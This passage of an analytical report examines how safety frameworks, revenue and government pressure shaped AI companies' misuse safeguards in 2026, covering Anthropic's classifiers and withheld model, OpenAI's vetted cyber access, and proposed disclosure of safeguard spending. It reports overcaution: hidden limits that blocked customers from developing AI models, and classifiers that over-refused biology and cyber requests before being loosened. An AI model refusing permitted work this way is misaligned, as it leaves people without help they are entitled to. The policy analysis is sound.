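By the day after the launch, Fortune (2026) was reporting customer complaints about hidden limits on using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the limits visible. In August it cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. With the next version, cyber safeguards interrupted users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often, and eligible businesses could avoid having their data stored, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

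These changes did not necessarily weaken protection. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to recognise harmless questions about symptoms or laboratory results, and the classifier still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The cyber change did partly loosen the safeguards, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software flaws, though not to develop attacks that exploit them. Anthropic had planned a similar limit in April, before it launched Fable 5 with a stricter one.

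Blocking biology requests is also becoming more expensive, because drug companies could be very good customers. Anthropic admits that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biological research or drug development, and it has opened an access programme for vetted life scientists, much like the one for security workers. The early classifiers are weak evidence of how firmly a company will keep its biology safeguards once doing so means turning away an industry.

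### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI kept its general models on sale and loosened the safeguards for vetted users. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, the same month it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. Users who prove their identity and show that they do defensive work get fewer refusals from the classifiers. GPT-5.4 was later OpenAI's first general-purpose model with High-level cyber safeguards.

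On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI opened its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered a smaller group GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model trained to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI judged its existing safeguards good enough for broad release and argued that companies should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Broad access also brings in more customers than Anthropic's approach.

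OpenAI's framework is more likely to have led to these safeguards than Anthropic's policy is to have led to the restrictions on Mythos. The framework required safeguards before the release of any model rated High, and OpenAI built them before Glasswing existed, so it was not copying Anthropic. But OpenAI also wrote that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold", because people were using better software and more computing power to get more hacking ability out of existing models. It may therefore have wanted many of the same protections for models below the High threshold.

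### Frameworks, revenue and government

Anthropic lost sales by withholding Mythos, but perhaps fewer than it seems. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. A company that cannot serve everyone loses fewer sales by serving only a few. Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5. Those high prices could reflect scarcity, but they could equally reflect what large companies would pay. A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose companies that maintain critical software. Willison (2026) accepted the safety case for the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds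 necessary to me*.

The government's pressure was inconsistent that spring. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported on 17 April that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos. But it also opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It pushed much harder in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Around 20 companies, all approved by the government, had early access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) traced the concern in Washington to the abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's cyber model, so the companies had helped to create the pressure by showing what their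 models could do.

The table gives a rough judgment of what drove each step, based on its timing and the reasons the companies gave.

| Step in 2026 | Safety framework | Commercial interest | Government pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds High-level cyber safeguards | Strong; required before release | Mostly against, because they block some honest users | No sign |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | None directly | Mixed; fewer sales, but computing power may have been short | Weak; talks but no order |
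| Anthropic launches Fable 5 with broad classifiers | Required for biology, not for cyber | Strong; allowed an earlier launch | Moderate; officials tested the safeguards |
| Anthropic adds a classifier after the ban | None directly | Strong; sales had stopped | Strong |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | No sign | Against | Strong |
| Anthropic blocks fewer cyber requests on Fable 5.1 | No sign | Strong | No sign |

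A framework clearly required the cyber safeguards in only one of these steps. Anthropic's decision in April is the best evidence that a company will sometimes protect the public when no threshold, law or order compels it to. It is weaker evidence of what other companies will do, because Anthropic has many employees who worry about catastrophe. Anthropic expected rivals to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If one of those rivals cares less, its customers are unlikely to demand the same restraint.

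### What outsiders can count

Staff numbers would be more direct evidence than dates, but the available figures are crude. Olson suggested in March 2026 that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which implies a few hundred. Any such estimate depends on job titles. An engineer who keeps a classifier fast may count as product staff, while a safety researcher may never work on misuse.

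Anthropic doubled its cyber-safeguard staff before the launch of Fable 5. That figure is more specific, but it could mean ten more people or a hundred. If the added staff came from product teams, total effort on safeguards rose, but if some had been working on biological safeguards, the doubling would overstate the benefit because that work lost people.

Counts of research papers are even harder to interpret. In an informal count up to 2025, a language model sorted 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title. Safety's share of the total was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But the count missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, and safety's share will fall when a company announces more products, even if its safety team is growing. A short post also counts as much as a paper reporting a year's work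 on a classifier.

### What companies would need to disclose

No AI company publishes its spending on safeguards by category of harm. A useful disclosure would cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, sexual images and users in distress, and would give for each:

- the number of full-time staff, and which teams any new ones came from
- the computing power used to train and run classifiers, as a share of the cost of running the main model
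- the rate of false refusals, with an estimate of the sales they cost
- any days of delay to a launch, and which unfinished safeguard caused them
- the hours that outside experts needed to break the safeguards.

Many safeguard costs cover more than one risk. If one classifier screens for both weapons and hacking, charging its full cost to each would count the money twice, and splitting it evenly could hide that the company built it for weapons. The company should list shared costs separately and explain what each system was originally for. Where exact numbers would help an attacker, it could publish ranges and have an outside auditor check the exact numbers.

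The figures would also have to go back at least a year before any new rule. Suppose a company adopts a threshold for biology, and its biological safeguards team grows from 20 people to 40 over the next year. If its fraud team, which has no threshold, grows from 20 to 30 over the same year, general expansion probably explains about ten of the biological team's 20 new people. The threshold may explain the other ten, unless the company's models also became much better at biology that year.
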